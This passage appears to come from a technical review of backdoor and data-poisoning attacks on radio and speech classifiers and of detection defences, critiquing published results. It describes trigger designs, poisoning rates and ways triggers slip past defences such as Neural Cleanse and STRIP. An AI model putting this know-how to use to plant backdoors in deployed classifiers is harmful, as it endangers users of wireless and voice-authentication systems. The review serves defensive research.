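At 8 decibels, poisoning 5% of the symbols gave an attack success rate of about 95%. To reach the same rate, the rotation attack needed 12% of the symbols poisoned, and an attack with two random patterns needed 15%. With 5% poisoned, the success rate stayed above 92% from −8 to 10 decibels, and clean accuracy was within about two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's.

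These rates are hard to reconcile with such a small trigger. At the amplifier setting in the simulation, about ten of the 160 samples in an OFDM symbol (6%) should have amplitudes between $0.9A$ and $A$. Raising each by at most $0.1A$ adds a trigger with no more than about 0.1% of the signal's power. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 decibels, the noise has about 5,000 times the trigger's power. Even an ideal detector using the whole symbol would have a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.03 for the trigger. The triggers in the test may have been stronger than the stated settings imply, or the classifier may have given the target label to many noisy signals that had no trigger, as may have happened in the explanation-guided attack.

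#### Three defences and a claim to be first

Salmi and Bogucka tried three standard defences, and all of them failed. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that sends every input to one label, and flags a label if its anomaly index exceeds 2, but the indices were between 0.92 and 1.13. STRIP disturbs an input and checks whether the model's answers stay unusually consistent, which would give low entropy. The average entropy was nearly the same for clean signals (1.83) and triggered ones (1.81). Activation clustering found groups with a separation score of 0.07, far below the 0.4 that would indicate poisoning.

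They say Neural Cleanse failed because the trigger is not an additive pattern, but their own test adds it to the signal. Salmi and Bogucka report the same range of anomaly indices, the same entropy gap of 0.02 and the same 54% figure for STRIP's detection confidence in their explanation-guided attack, although it used a different trigger and a different simulated dataset. Such different experiments are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the results need an independent check.

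Salmi and Bogucka's 2025 attack is new in that the attacker creates the poisoned training signals at the transmitter. They call it the first physical backdoor attack of its kind, which is true only in that narrow sense. In Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's earlier attack, the attacker rotated a signal before sending it, and in Huang, Liu and Wang's, the attacker transmitted the trigger on top of another signal. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, also cite an earlier attack on systems that choose the direction of a radio beam, in which the attacker activates the backdoor by placing objects in the surroundings.

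#### A fuller simulation

The explanation-guided attack was tested under more realistic conditions. Salmi and Bogucka passed the triggered signals through a simulated amplifier that saturates gradually and three fading paths with delays of 0, 2 and 4 samples, and applied a random phase to each symbol. The classifier received only the distorted signals. The success rates of 68.7% to 80.3% reported earlier come from this test. The clipping attack's rates were much higher, at 92% to 95%, but the two attacks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the channel alone.

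Even this test leaves out the trigger's separate path, since the attacker adds the trigger to a signal before sending it. It does include the risk that the receiver will discard the trigger. An OFDM transmitter copies the end of each symbol to its beginning to protect the symbol from late reflections, and the receiver discards the copy. In this simulation the copy took up 128 of the 640 samples. The attacker doesn't know the copy's length, and a trigger that fell entirely within it would never reach the classifier.

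### Changing the meaning of one transmission

In semantic communication, a neural network turns data such as a photograph directly into a short radio signal that preserves the information the receiver needs. A second network at the receiver recovers the content or its meaning. The system saves bandwidth because it doesn't have to deliver every bit exactly.

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, simulated two transmitters sending images to one receiver at the same time. Each image comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and is sent as 100 complex samples instead of 3,072 pixel values. The receiver uses separate networks for each transmitter to rebuild its image and assign it a class. The attack targets this class, which serves as the image's "meaning".

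Without the attack, the receiver gets $y=h_1x_1+h_2x_2+n$, where each $h$ is a single random fading coefficient. The attacker adds a third transmission:

$$y^{(t)}=h_1x_1+h_2x_2+h_tx_t+n.$$

The trigger $x_t$ is a fixed random pattern of 100 complex values. In each poisoned training step, the attacker adds it to the received signal and trains the second transmitter's classifier to output the target class. The networks that reconstruct images still train on the correct images. Because $h_t$ varies during training, the classifier can learn to detect the trigger at different strengths and phases. Training an audio model with simulated room echoes works similarly.

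Sagduyu and colleagues describe an attacker who injects the trigger over the air during training. A radio transmission can't change a training label, so the attacker also needs access to the labels or to the training itself.

Tests of the attack used a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. The success rate for the second transmitter stayed high over a broad range of trigger powers and poisoning rates, and fell as either decreased. Across all settings and both transmitters, classification accuracy without the trigger fell by an average of only 0.07%. The quality of the rebuilt images also fell only slightly, by 0.12 decibels on one standard measure and 1.35% on another.

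The trigger is "low-power" only relative to the legitimate signals. At one tested setting, it had a tenth of the signal's power (10 decibels less) and the noise had a hundredth, so the trigger was ten times as powerful as the noise.

For the first transmitter, the share of triggered images assigned to the target class stayed near 10%. Sagduyu and colleagues take this to mean that the attack leaves that transmitter largely unaffected. A classifier that was always right on a balanced test set of ten classes would choose the target 10% of the time, but so would one that guessed at random. The first transmitter's accuracy while the trigger is active would distinguish these two cases, and they don't report it in their discussion of the attack.

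#### Missing by one sample

These results depend on perfect timing. When the trigger's offset in testing differed from its offset in training, the success rate fell almost to chance, as would be expected, since a random pattern barely resembles a shifted copy of itself. The classifier also has separate weights for each position, like the command recognisers that missed a chirp when it was moved.

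Training with random offsets largely solved the timing problem within a limited range, as random placement does for audio triggers. With the trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and a poisoning rate of 10%, training on a range of 5 offsets kept 94.6% of the success rate achieved with perfect timing, and a range of 10 kept 91.5%. The attacker still has to time the transmission to within a few samples. The simulation also leaves out frequency error, which would distort the trigger even if it arrived on time.

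#### Training with triggers and correct labels

To defend the receiver, Sagduyu and colleagues add trigger waveforms to some training signals but keep the correct labels. Training on these signals alternates with ordinary training and with the attacker's poisoned steps. The success rate for the second transmitter fell close to chance at every trigger power and poisoning rate they tested. Average accuracy was 0.32% higher than with no attack or defence, and image quality also improved slightly. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that training on disturbed signals made the receiver more robust in general.

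How much the defender must know about the trigger is less clear. Sagduyu and colleagues say that the defence uses independently generated waveforms and doesn't require the attacker's exact trigger, but their equation uses the same symbol, $x_t$, for the defender's waveforms and the attacker's trigger. If the two were identical, the defender would be cancelling a known trigger. Even if they were independent, they came from the same kind of random process, so the result doesn't show that the defence works against a differently constructed trigger. The defender also needs some control over training, because an attacker who ran all of it could leave out the defensive steps.

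### The channel as the trigger

Wan and colleagues backdoor a semantic communication system without using a trigger waveform. In one version, the system rebuilds an image of the attacker's choice when the channel's fading follows a different statistical pattern. In the other, it does so when the noise power is different. The attacker controls the training but doesn't have to alter the input image or send anything later, because the channel may reach the trigger condition by itself. TrojanRoom similarly uses the echoes of a particular room as its trigger.

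Wan and colleagues report a nearly perfect attack success rate in simulations with four system designs and three image datasets. They argue that channels vary naturally, but this variation could also make the attack less secret. As with triggers based on rain and other everyday sounds, a common channel condition would expose the backdoor, while an attacker could wait a long time for a rare one.

### Real recordings without transmitted triggers

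Some radio experiments use signals from real hardware. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used five sets of Wi-Fi and LoRa recordings, including one they made themselves with ten LoRa transmitters. They attacked pre-trained models, which turn a recording into a vector that a developer's own classifier uses to identify the device. The attacker retrains such a model to produce a preset vector for each of eight triggers, without data from the devices the developer wants to identify.

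Each trigger was a burst of 48 random samples, about 22 decibels weaker than the signal. The triggers made the backdoored classifiers misidentify the device in 73% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The same triggers reduced the accuracy of clean models by at most 5.75 points, so most of the effect came from the backdoor. The attacker had less control over which wrong device the classifier predicted. In the worst case, the eight triggers produced predictions of only two different devices.

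Zhao and colleagues had real transmitters available, but they added the triggers to the recordings afterwards. Half of the triggers are sign-reversed copies of the others. If a separate transmitter sent the trigger, a 180-degree phase shift in its channel would turn one trigger into its opposite, and the classifier might name a different device from the one the attacker intended.

Tang and colleagues' malware adds the trigger after the signal is received. They mention that an attacker could instead insert it at a compromised transmitter, but they did not test this.

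| Attack | Signals | How the trigger reached the classifier in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier clipping | Simulated | Added directly to the test signal |
| Explanation-guided, modulation | Simulated | Through a simulated transmitter and channel, together with the signal |
| Semantic, two transmitters | Simulated | Through its own simulated channel |
| Semantic, channel as trigger | Simulated | The simulated channel was the trigger |
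| Tang and colleagues' optimised trigger | Recorded from real radios | Added to the recording |
| Pre-trained fingerprinting models | Recorded from real radios | Added to the recording |

No real antenna transmitted the trigger in any of these experiments, so the evidence that a radio trigger can survive transmission comes entirely from simulation. Hardware tests may exist in neighbouring fields such as radar and Wi-Fi sensing. The audio experiments suggest that the difference between simulated and real transmission could be large, since the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' data-poisoning attack fell by more than half in real rooms when they had not prepared the trigger for echoes.

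## Detecting and removing audio and radio backdoors

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in each recording or signal the model receives. A company that trains its own model on downloaded data can do all three. A company that outsources the training has its own data and the returned weights, but can't see what the trainer did with that data. A business that pays to use someone else's speech service may have only the service's answers to work with.

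Most general-purpose defences come from image recognition, where the standard trigger was a small patch in a fixed place, like the yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs. Few audio or radio triggers resemble such a patch, which explains many of the failures below.

### Searching the training data

When an attacker relabels a recording, its sound and its label no longer match. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect their own inaudible attack, but they did not test the idea. The defender would compute acoustic features such as MFCCs for every file, cluster similar files, and remove any file that sits far from others with the same label. This method would detect wrong labels rather than triggers, so it might catch a file whose trigger nobody can hear, but it is unlikely to catch a clean-label attack such as FlowMur.

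In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs each training example through it and records the output of the last hidden layer. A backdoored network can reach the target label by recognising either the normal features of that class or features connected with the trigger. The defender therefore sorts the examples of each label into two groups by these outputs and checks whether the groups are clearly separate. If they are, the defender can remove the suspicious group and retrain the model.

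In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Huang, Liu and Wang tested activation clustering on their own radio attack. Their poisoned examples look like BPSK and carry the correct BPSK label, but to the network they resemble 8PSK signals with the trigger. They reduced the network's activations to a few dimensions with independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into statistically independent parts, and then ran k-means with two groups. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 decibels, the examples labelled 8PSK formed one cluster and those labelled BPSK formed two. Detection became more reliable as the trigger got longer, and the noise level made little difference. They conclude that the method reliably detects any trigger long enough for the attack to work.

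The test was easy because poisoned examples made up 40% of the BPSK class. If an attacker instead poisoned 1% of 10,000 recordings of ten equally common words, and took all 100 poisoned files from words other than the target, those files would make up only about 9% of the target class. K-means might then split the class along some larger natural difference. This happened to Fortier and colleagues, whose two groups separated men from women.

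K-means returns two groups whenever it is set to find two, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether the split is meaningful. Huang, Liu and Wang check whether the examples form two clusters but give no numerical threshold. Salmi and Bogucka used a threshold in their amplifier attack, and the separation score fell far below it.

### Screening voice accounts for one kind of trigger

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, check recordings when a customer enrols, before anyone trains a model on them. They designed the check to detect Cai and colleagues' pitch attack, which raises the speaker's pitch and inserts a short high-pitched sound. They also look for simpler poisoning, in which an attacker replaces some of a customer's recordings with recordings of the attacker's own voice.

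The detector first measures the energy around a set of high frequencies and marks any moment when that energy rises well above the recording's average. It then calculates the average pitch, the energy above 4 kHz, and how much each of these varies. A weighted sum of these four values is the recording's score, and the scores of all ten recordings in an account decide whether the account passes, fails or goes to a person for review. As a second check, a small convolutional network classifies accounts as legitimate, triggered or partly replaced.

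(As printed, the rule passes an account when most of its recordings look suspicious. The published examples follow the sensible version, in which an account with 11% suspicious recordings passes and one with 100% fails.)

In the experiments, 5% of accounts had the trigger in all ten recordings, and another 5% had half their recordings replaced. Each recording lasted three seconds.

| | LibriSpeech | VoxCeleb | Both combined |
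|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate after the defence | 4.17% | 11.11% | 15.22% |
| Share of triggered examples found | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Share of "triggered" verdicts that were correct | 81% | 71% | 73% |

In their introduction, Mohammadi and colleagues describe this as a fall from 95% to between 5% and 15%, but they took the 95% from Cai and colleagues, who attacked command recognisers with one-second words. They don't describe training a backdoored authentication system of their own, so the figures after the defence probably give the share of triggered accounts that the detector missed. The VoxCeleb test set also had only 204 accounts, about ten of which would contain triggers, so 11.11% may well be one account in nine.

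False alarms are common compared with real attacks. On the full VoxCeleb set, the first check wrongly flagged 28 legitimate accounts and sent another 59 for review, when only about 49 accounts contained triggers. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that background noise, unusual speech or partial silence may have caused the false alarms. Average pitch counts directly towards the score, so people with high voices may also be more likely to fail.

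The check takes four to six seconds per account and doesn't require retraining the authentication model. But the defender has to know which frequencies to examine, and a trigger that changes only the speaker's rhythm or the timing of some frequencies might leave all four measurements close to normal.

### Training on randomly rotated signals

A defender who controls the training of a radio classifier can weaken a phase-rotation trigger by rotating every training example by a random angle $\varphi$ and keeping its label. Suppose the attacker has rotated a 16QAM signal by $\theta$ and labelled it 8PSK. After the defender's rotation, the total angle is $\varphi+\theta$. If $\varphi$ is equally likely to be any angle, so is $\varphi+\theta$, and the poisoned signal looks like any other 16QAM signal.

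The wrong labels are still in the training data, but the network can no longer associate them with a trigger, so they act as ordinary label noise. If 900 16QAM signals are labelled correctly and 100 are labelled 8PSK, and nothing distinguishes the two sets, the best prediction for all of them is 16QAM.

Random rotation made the classifier much less accurate when Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried it against their own attack, probably because the classifier had to recognise every constellation at every orientation. Rotation does not remove the information that distinguishes one modulation type from another, so a larger network or more training data might recover some of the lost accuracy.

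Rotation is also much less useful against a trigger that the attacker adds to the signal. If $t$ is such a trigger, then

$$e^{i\varphi}(x+t)=e^{i\varphi}x+e^{i\varphi}t.$$

The trigger turns with the signal, but its strength and timing stay the same, so the network can still learn it. (Sagduyu and colleagues' defence for semantic communication instead adds trigger-like waveforms to the training signals and keeps the labels correct.)

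### Searching a trained model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, needs the model's weights and some clean inputs. For each label $y$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to everything:

$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_x L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot p),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_i|m_i|.$$

Here $p$ is the pattern on the patch, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell of the input. Where $m_i=1$ the patch hides the input completely, and where $m_i=0$ it has no effect. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the patch small. If the model has a backdoor, the search should find a much smaller patch for the target label than for the others, because it can find something close to the trigger.

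The anomaly index measures how unusual the size of a label's patch is. It is the distance between the patch's size and the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. For example, if ten labels have patches with sizes of 12 and every whole number from 47 to 55, the median size is 50.5 and the median distance is 2.5. The smallest patch then has an index of $38.5/(1.4826\times2.5)\approx10.4$. The usual threshold is 2, so the defender would flag that label. If the smallest patch had a size of 45 instead of 12, its index would be about 1.5 and the label would pass.

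Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their small convolutional network for Speech Commands. The anomaly index was 1.40 for the data-poisoning attack and 1.59 for the outsourced one. Both are below the detection threshold of 2, so the defence missed both attacks. They give no index for an unpoisoned network, so it is unclear whether 1.59 is higher than normal. Tang and colleagues include that comparison for their radio attack. They tested modulation classification and fingerprinting with all three trigger arrangements, with and without changed labels, and every index was below 2.

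A method that looks for patches is poorly suited to Zhang and colleagues' trigger, which spreads across most of the spectrogram. The spectrogram in their example has 15,996 cells. A mask that covers every cell at a strength of 1% has a total size of about 160, the same as a solid patch of 160 cells, so the target label may not stand out. The trigger can also start at any moment, whereas the search looks for a patch in one position. If the trigger is a change of pitch or a phase rotation, there may be no fixed patch to find, because its effect depends on the signal.

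This doesn't fully explain the radio result. Tang and colleagues' trigger affects at most a tenth of the samples, always the same ones, so it is fairly close to a patch. The search may have failed because small changes can push a radio classifier towards any label, in which case the target label would not look unusual. Tang and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

### Removing neurons

Fine-Pruning also needs the weights and some clean data. It assumes that a backdoor tends to use neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs, such as the ones Gu and colleagues found in their street-sign model. The defender measures how strongly each neuron responds to clean inputs, removes the least active ones, then briefly trains the remaining network on clean data to restore its accuracy.

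Zhang and colleagues tried pruning on DeepSpeaker, one of their speaker-identification networks. They found no level of pruning that gave a low attack success rate while barely reducing clean accuracy. But they say they removed the most active neurons first, and they don't specify whether they measured activation on clean or triggered speech. This order would make more sense if they used triggered speech. If they used clean speech, it would destroy the recogniser before reaching the idle neurons, and the result would be weak evidence about Fine-Pruning. They also don't mention the retraining step.

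Mohammadi and colleagues describe pruning, which removes dormant neurons, as the usual first step. In their comparison of defences against the pitch attack, the attack still succeeds about 65% of the time after pruning and about 45% after fine-tuning, although elsewhere the paper gives 65% for fine-tuning. Pruning did too much damage to clean transcripts when Yun and colleagues tried it on a backdoored speech encoder.

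### Mixing each input with other recordings

STRIP checks inputs one at a time while a model is in use. It needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. The defender mixes several copies of the input with different clean recordings and checks how certain the model is about each mixture. Mixing "left" or "stop" into a recording of "yes" should make a normal model less sure, but if the input contains a strong trigger, the model may keep giving the target label with high confidence.

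Entropy measures this uncertainty. If the model gives answer $i$ a probability of $p_i$ for one mixture, the entropy is

$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

STRIP averages the entropy of the model's predictions over all the mixtures and flags inputs whose average is unusually low. With ten possible answers, the entropy is 0.11 bits if the model gives one answer 99% probability and divides the rest equally, 1 bit if it splits the probability evenly between two answers, and 3.32 bits if it gives all ten equal probability.

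Predictions concentrated on one class have low entropy, but Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write that a backdoor makes the predictions "concentrate on one specific class with high entropy". The mistake doesn't change their result. On their ResNet command recogniser, clean and triggered recordings had similar entropy distributions, so no threshold could have separated them well, whether it flagged high or low entropy. Their trigger is also very quiet, and the added speech probably drowns it out.

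Tang and colleagues describe the method correctly and report a similar result for radio. The entropy distributions for triggered and clean signals closely matched, with most values between 0 and 0.4. These are low for a classifier with 24 classes, whose entropy can reach 4.58 bits. The model apparently stayed confident about clean signals even after they were disturbed, so the disturbance may have been too weak for a fair test.

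STRIP does much better in tests by people who were not trying to beat it. Wang and colleagues ran it on seven audio attacks and found it nearly perfect against three that add a sound to the speech, but much weaker against those that use emotion or room echoes. The recording that STRIP mixes in can destroy these triggers along with the speech.

### Rounding and smoothing the waveform

A defender can also process every input to try to damage the trigger. To do this, the defender doesn't need to access the model's weights or decide which inputs are suspicious.

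Quantisation rounds each sample to one of a limited number of levels, such as 256 with 8 bits, so small details disappear. A median filter replaces each sample with the median of itself and its neighbours. For example, a filter three samples wide changes the 40 in 2, 40, 3 to 3. This removes isolated spikes but leaves slow changes mostly intact.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on the outsourced version of their attack, using the small convolutional network and the spoken digits of AudioMNIST.

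| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 96.95% | 98.94% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 96.14% | 98.07% |
| Median filter, 3 samples | 95.72% | 96.75% |
| Median filter, 5 samples | 97.07% | 98.94% |
| Median filter, 7 samples | 96.88% | 98.94% |
| Median filter, 9 samples | 96.88% | 98.72% |

The treatments barely affected either the attack or clean accuracy. A defender could therefore use stronger processing, at least until clean accuracy began to suffer, but the results don't show what effect that would have. Speech files commonly use 16 bits, so the treatment in the first row may make no real change. A median filter works best on brief spikes, whereas this trigger plays throughout the recording.

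Other triggers are more fragile. Wang and colleagues point out that low-pass filtering and resampling can neutralise the optimised trigger of TrojanModel, a 2023 attack on speech recognition. Voice activity detection also reduced the success of some attacks on Whisper and on models that answer spoken questions.

### SpeechGuard: finding a trigger and removing it

*SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) adds a repair step so that a user whose recording happens to contain the trigger still gets an answer. Xin and Lv posted the paper in July 2026, but it dates from a 2024 conference. Its experiments use small command recognisers.

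For the first stage, they adapt STRIP to sound. Simply adding two recordings gives uneven results because some are much louder than others. They therefore scale the added recording $p$ to a fixed level relative to the input $x$:

$$x'=x+\alpha p,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p(t)^2}}.$$

They set $q$ to 10 decibels, which gives the added recording a tenth of the input's energy. They used 100 recordings for mixing and another 1,000 clean ones to set the entropy threshold.

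The experiments used three triggers (random noise, an environmental sound and a tone) and poisoned 1% of the training data. The paper calls the tone ultrasonic, but its frequency is 6 kHz, which is audible. When the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs, the detector missed at most 1.5% of triggered inputs on a convolutional network but between 2.9% and 16.1% on an LSTM. Allowing 5% false alarms reduced the highest miss rate to 10%.

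The second stage tries to remove the trigger from each flagged recording. It divides the recording into cells by short time frame and frequency band, as in a spectrogram, and applies a mask that keeps some cells and deletes the rest. The ideal mask keeps only the cells where the speech has more energy than the trigger. Speech leaves many cells nearly empty, so a trigger often occupies cells that the recogniser doesn't need. A fully connected network learns to predict the mask from the triggered recording, using five frames at a time. A softer mask, which reduces the energy in cells instead of deleting them, preserved more of the speech but worked less well, because the backdoored model responded to what remained of the trigger.

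Repair reduced the attack success rate from at least 97.95% to between 0.35% and 9.38%. When the trigger was the environmental sound or the tone, the models recognised 86% to 95% of the repaired words. Random noise was harder because it covers most of the spectrogram, so removing it also removed much of the speech. On Speech Commands, accuracy after repair was only 61%.

The low attack success rates after repair don't count triggered recordings that the detector misses. In the worst case, the detector missed 16.1% of triggered recordings, and the attack would succeed on nearly all of those. Repair would fail on about 1.5% of the rest, so the overall attack success rate would be about 17%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be about 8%.

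Repairing clean recordings by mistake also lowers accuracy on them, by up to 36 percentage points for the mask trained on random noise. But if the detector flags only 5% of clean recordings, overall accuracy falls by less than 2 points.

The more serious problem is that the defender lacks the data to train the mask. Calculating the ideal mask requires knowing the speech and the trigger separately. Xin and Lv calculate it from 100 flagged recordings and corresponding clean ones, typically with the same label. A real defender has no clean version of a flagged recording, and can't use the backdoored model to find the correct label because it outputs the attacker's chosen label. The experiment therefore shows what a mask can do with good training data, but not how a defender would get that data.

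### STEP: two opposite tests

STEP, a detector that Wang and colleagues described in March 2026, needs less information than STRIP. It uses only a set of clean recordings and the model's predicted label, which is often all that a commercial service provides. It combines STRIP's idea that a trigger can be unusually strong with the observation that many audio triggers are also unusually fragile.

One test mixes the input $x$ with other speech until the original content is hard to recognise:

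$$\tilde x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{\text{rand}}.$$

STEP uses three values of $\alpha$ and five random recordings for each, and records how often the label changes. A clean recording's label should change often, so if the label hardly ever changes, a trigger may be controlling it.

The other test makes 11 changes to the audio, such as adding noise or room echoes, reducing existing echoes, resampling, low-pass filtering and changing the speed slightly. A good model should still recognise the speaker or word after these changes. If the label changes, the distortion may have broken a trigger that was causing the wrong label.

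The two tests give 3 numbers and 11 yes-or-no results. For each set, STEP trains a one-class classifier, which learns what clean recordings look like and scores new ones by how much they differ. No examples of attacks are necessary. STEP then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings. If the variances are 0.04 for the distortion score and 0.01 for the mixing score, the mixing score gets a weight of

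$$\beta=\frac{1/0.01}{1/0.04+1/0.01}=0.8.$$

Wang and colleagues tested STEP on an x-vector network that identifies speakers from LibriSpeech. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a triggered recording gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The equal error rate is the share of clean recordings the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set so that it misses an equal share of triggered ones.

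| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 99.97% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Raised pitch with a high sound | 91.61% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Audio effects (JingleBack) | 88.42% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Emotion (EmoBack) | 76.56% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echoes (TrojanRoom) | 76.23% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
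| Average | 90.39% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

An average error of 4.54% is low for a research benchmark but could be a nuisance in practice. If a service receives 10,000 recordings a day and ten contain a trigger, the detector would catch nine or ten of those but also wrongly flag about 450 clean recordings. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

Each test covers cases that the other misses. The mixing test alone had an equal error rate of 0.94% on the fixed tone but 45.30% on emotion, which is close to guessing. The distortion test's rates were 17.47% on the tone and 6.60% on emotion. The combined test did slightly worse than the distortion test alone on emotion and room echoes, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect needs both.

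STEP also worked on other models. Its equal error rate was 3.59% on ECAPA-TDNN and 4.4% on x-vector when x-vector recognised commands instead of speakers. On two other command recognisers, the rate was higher, at 10.6% and 11.7%. Against Zhai and colleagues' tone attack on a speaker-verification system, it was 1.2%.

These results are harder to interpret because the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most attacks need. A backdoor from lighter poisoning might behave differently in both tests. The "ultrasonic" trigger is also puzzling because both datasets use audio sampled at 16 kHz, which can't contain ultrasound. Wang and colleagues don't give the tone's frequency or mention converting the files.

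In the meeting-room test, STEP flagged all the replayed recordings that had triggered the backdoor, about 175 of the 180 made. But the STEP paper reports no false-alarm rate for clean recordings replayed the same way. A detector trained on clean digital files might flag any recording that has passed through a loudspeaker and a room, so the perfect score is hard to interpret without that rate.

#### Image defences on the same attacks

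Wang and colleagues also tested three image defences that do not need the model's weights, and all three did badly. SCALE-UP checks whether the label stays the same when the defender brightens an image or, for audio, turns up the volume. Its AUROC was about 50% on every attack, because speech systems commonly adjust each recording to a standard volume, which cancels the change. Its AUROC was above 98% on the speaker-verification system, which doesn't make this adjustment.

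NEO hides part of the input to see whether the label changes. The audio version, which replaced random 100-millisecond segments with noise, scored about 50%. A trigger such as an echo or a change of emotion affects the entire recording, so hiding a short segment leaves most of the trigger in place.

TeCo assumes that triggered inputs keep their label under distortion more consistently than clean ones. The opposite was true for six of the seven attacks. TeCo's AUROC on room echoes was 4.77%, so reversing the rule would have given 95.23%, almost as good as STEP. The original rule worked on the ultrasonic tone, with an AUROC of 85.36%. Distortion therefore reveals many audio triggers, but a defender can't assume that it always affects them in the same direction.

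### Who chose the tests

Researchers presenting an attack usually choose the defences they test it against, and have little reason to look for one that stops it. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack beat five defences, but they ran the tests on different networks. For example, they tried Neural Cleanse on the small command recogniser, STRIP on the ResNet, and pruning on DeepSpeaker. They suggest two other defences, clustering acoustic features and majority voting among models trained on different datasets, but tested neither. Tang and colleagues tested only Neural Cleanse and STRIP. They criticise the rotation attack because outlier detectors could find it, but did not run such a detector on their own trigger.

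Researchers who present a defence also choose the attacks they test it against. Mohammadi and colleagues tested one backdoor, and Xin and Lv tested three added sounds. Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range, but not Zhang and colleagues' inaudible trigger or Shi and colleagues' optimised everyday sounds. STEP might do well against these, but the published results don't show it.

The published tests of these three audio defences, and of Huang, Liu and Wang's use of activation clustering on radio signals, did not include an attacker who knew about the defence. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to pass both of STEP's tests, because a trigger that survives distortion also tends to dominate when the defender mixes in other speech. They did not test this and call it an open problem. Mohammadi and colleagues cite evidence that attackers who expect pruning can defeat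 it. In the voice-anonymisation test on speaker-activated backdoors, the attack worked more than half the time once the attacker had prepared for that defence during training.
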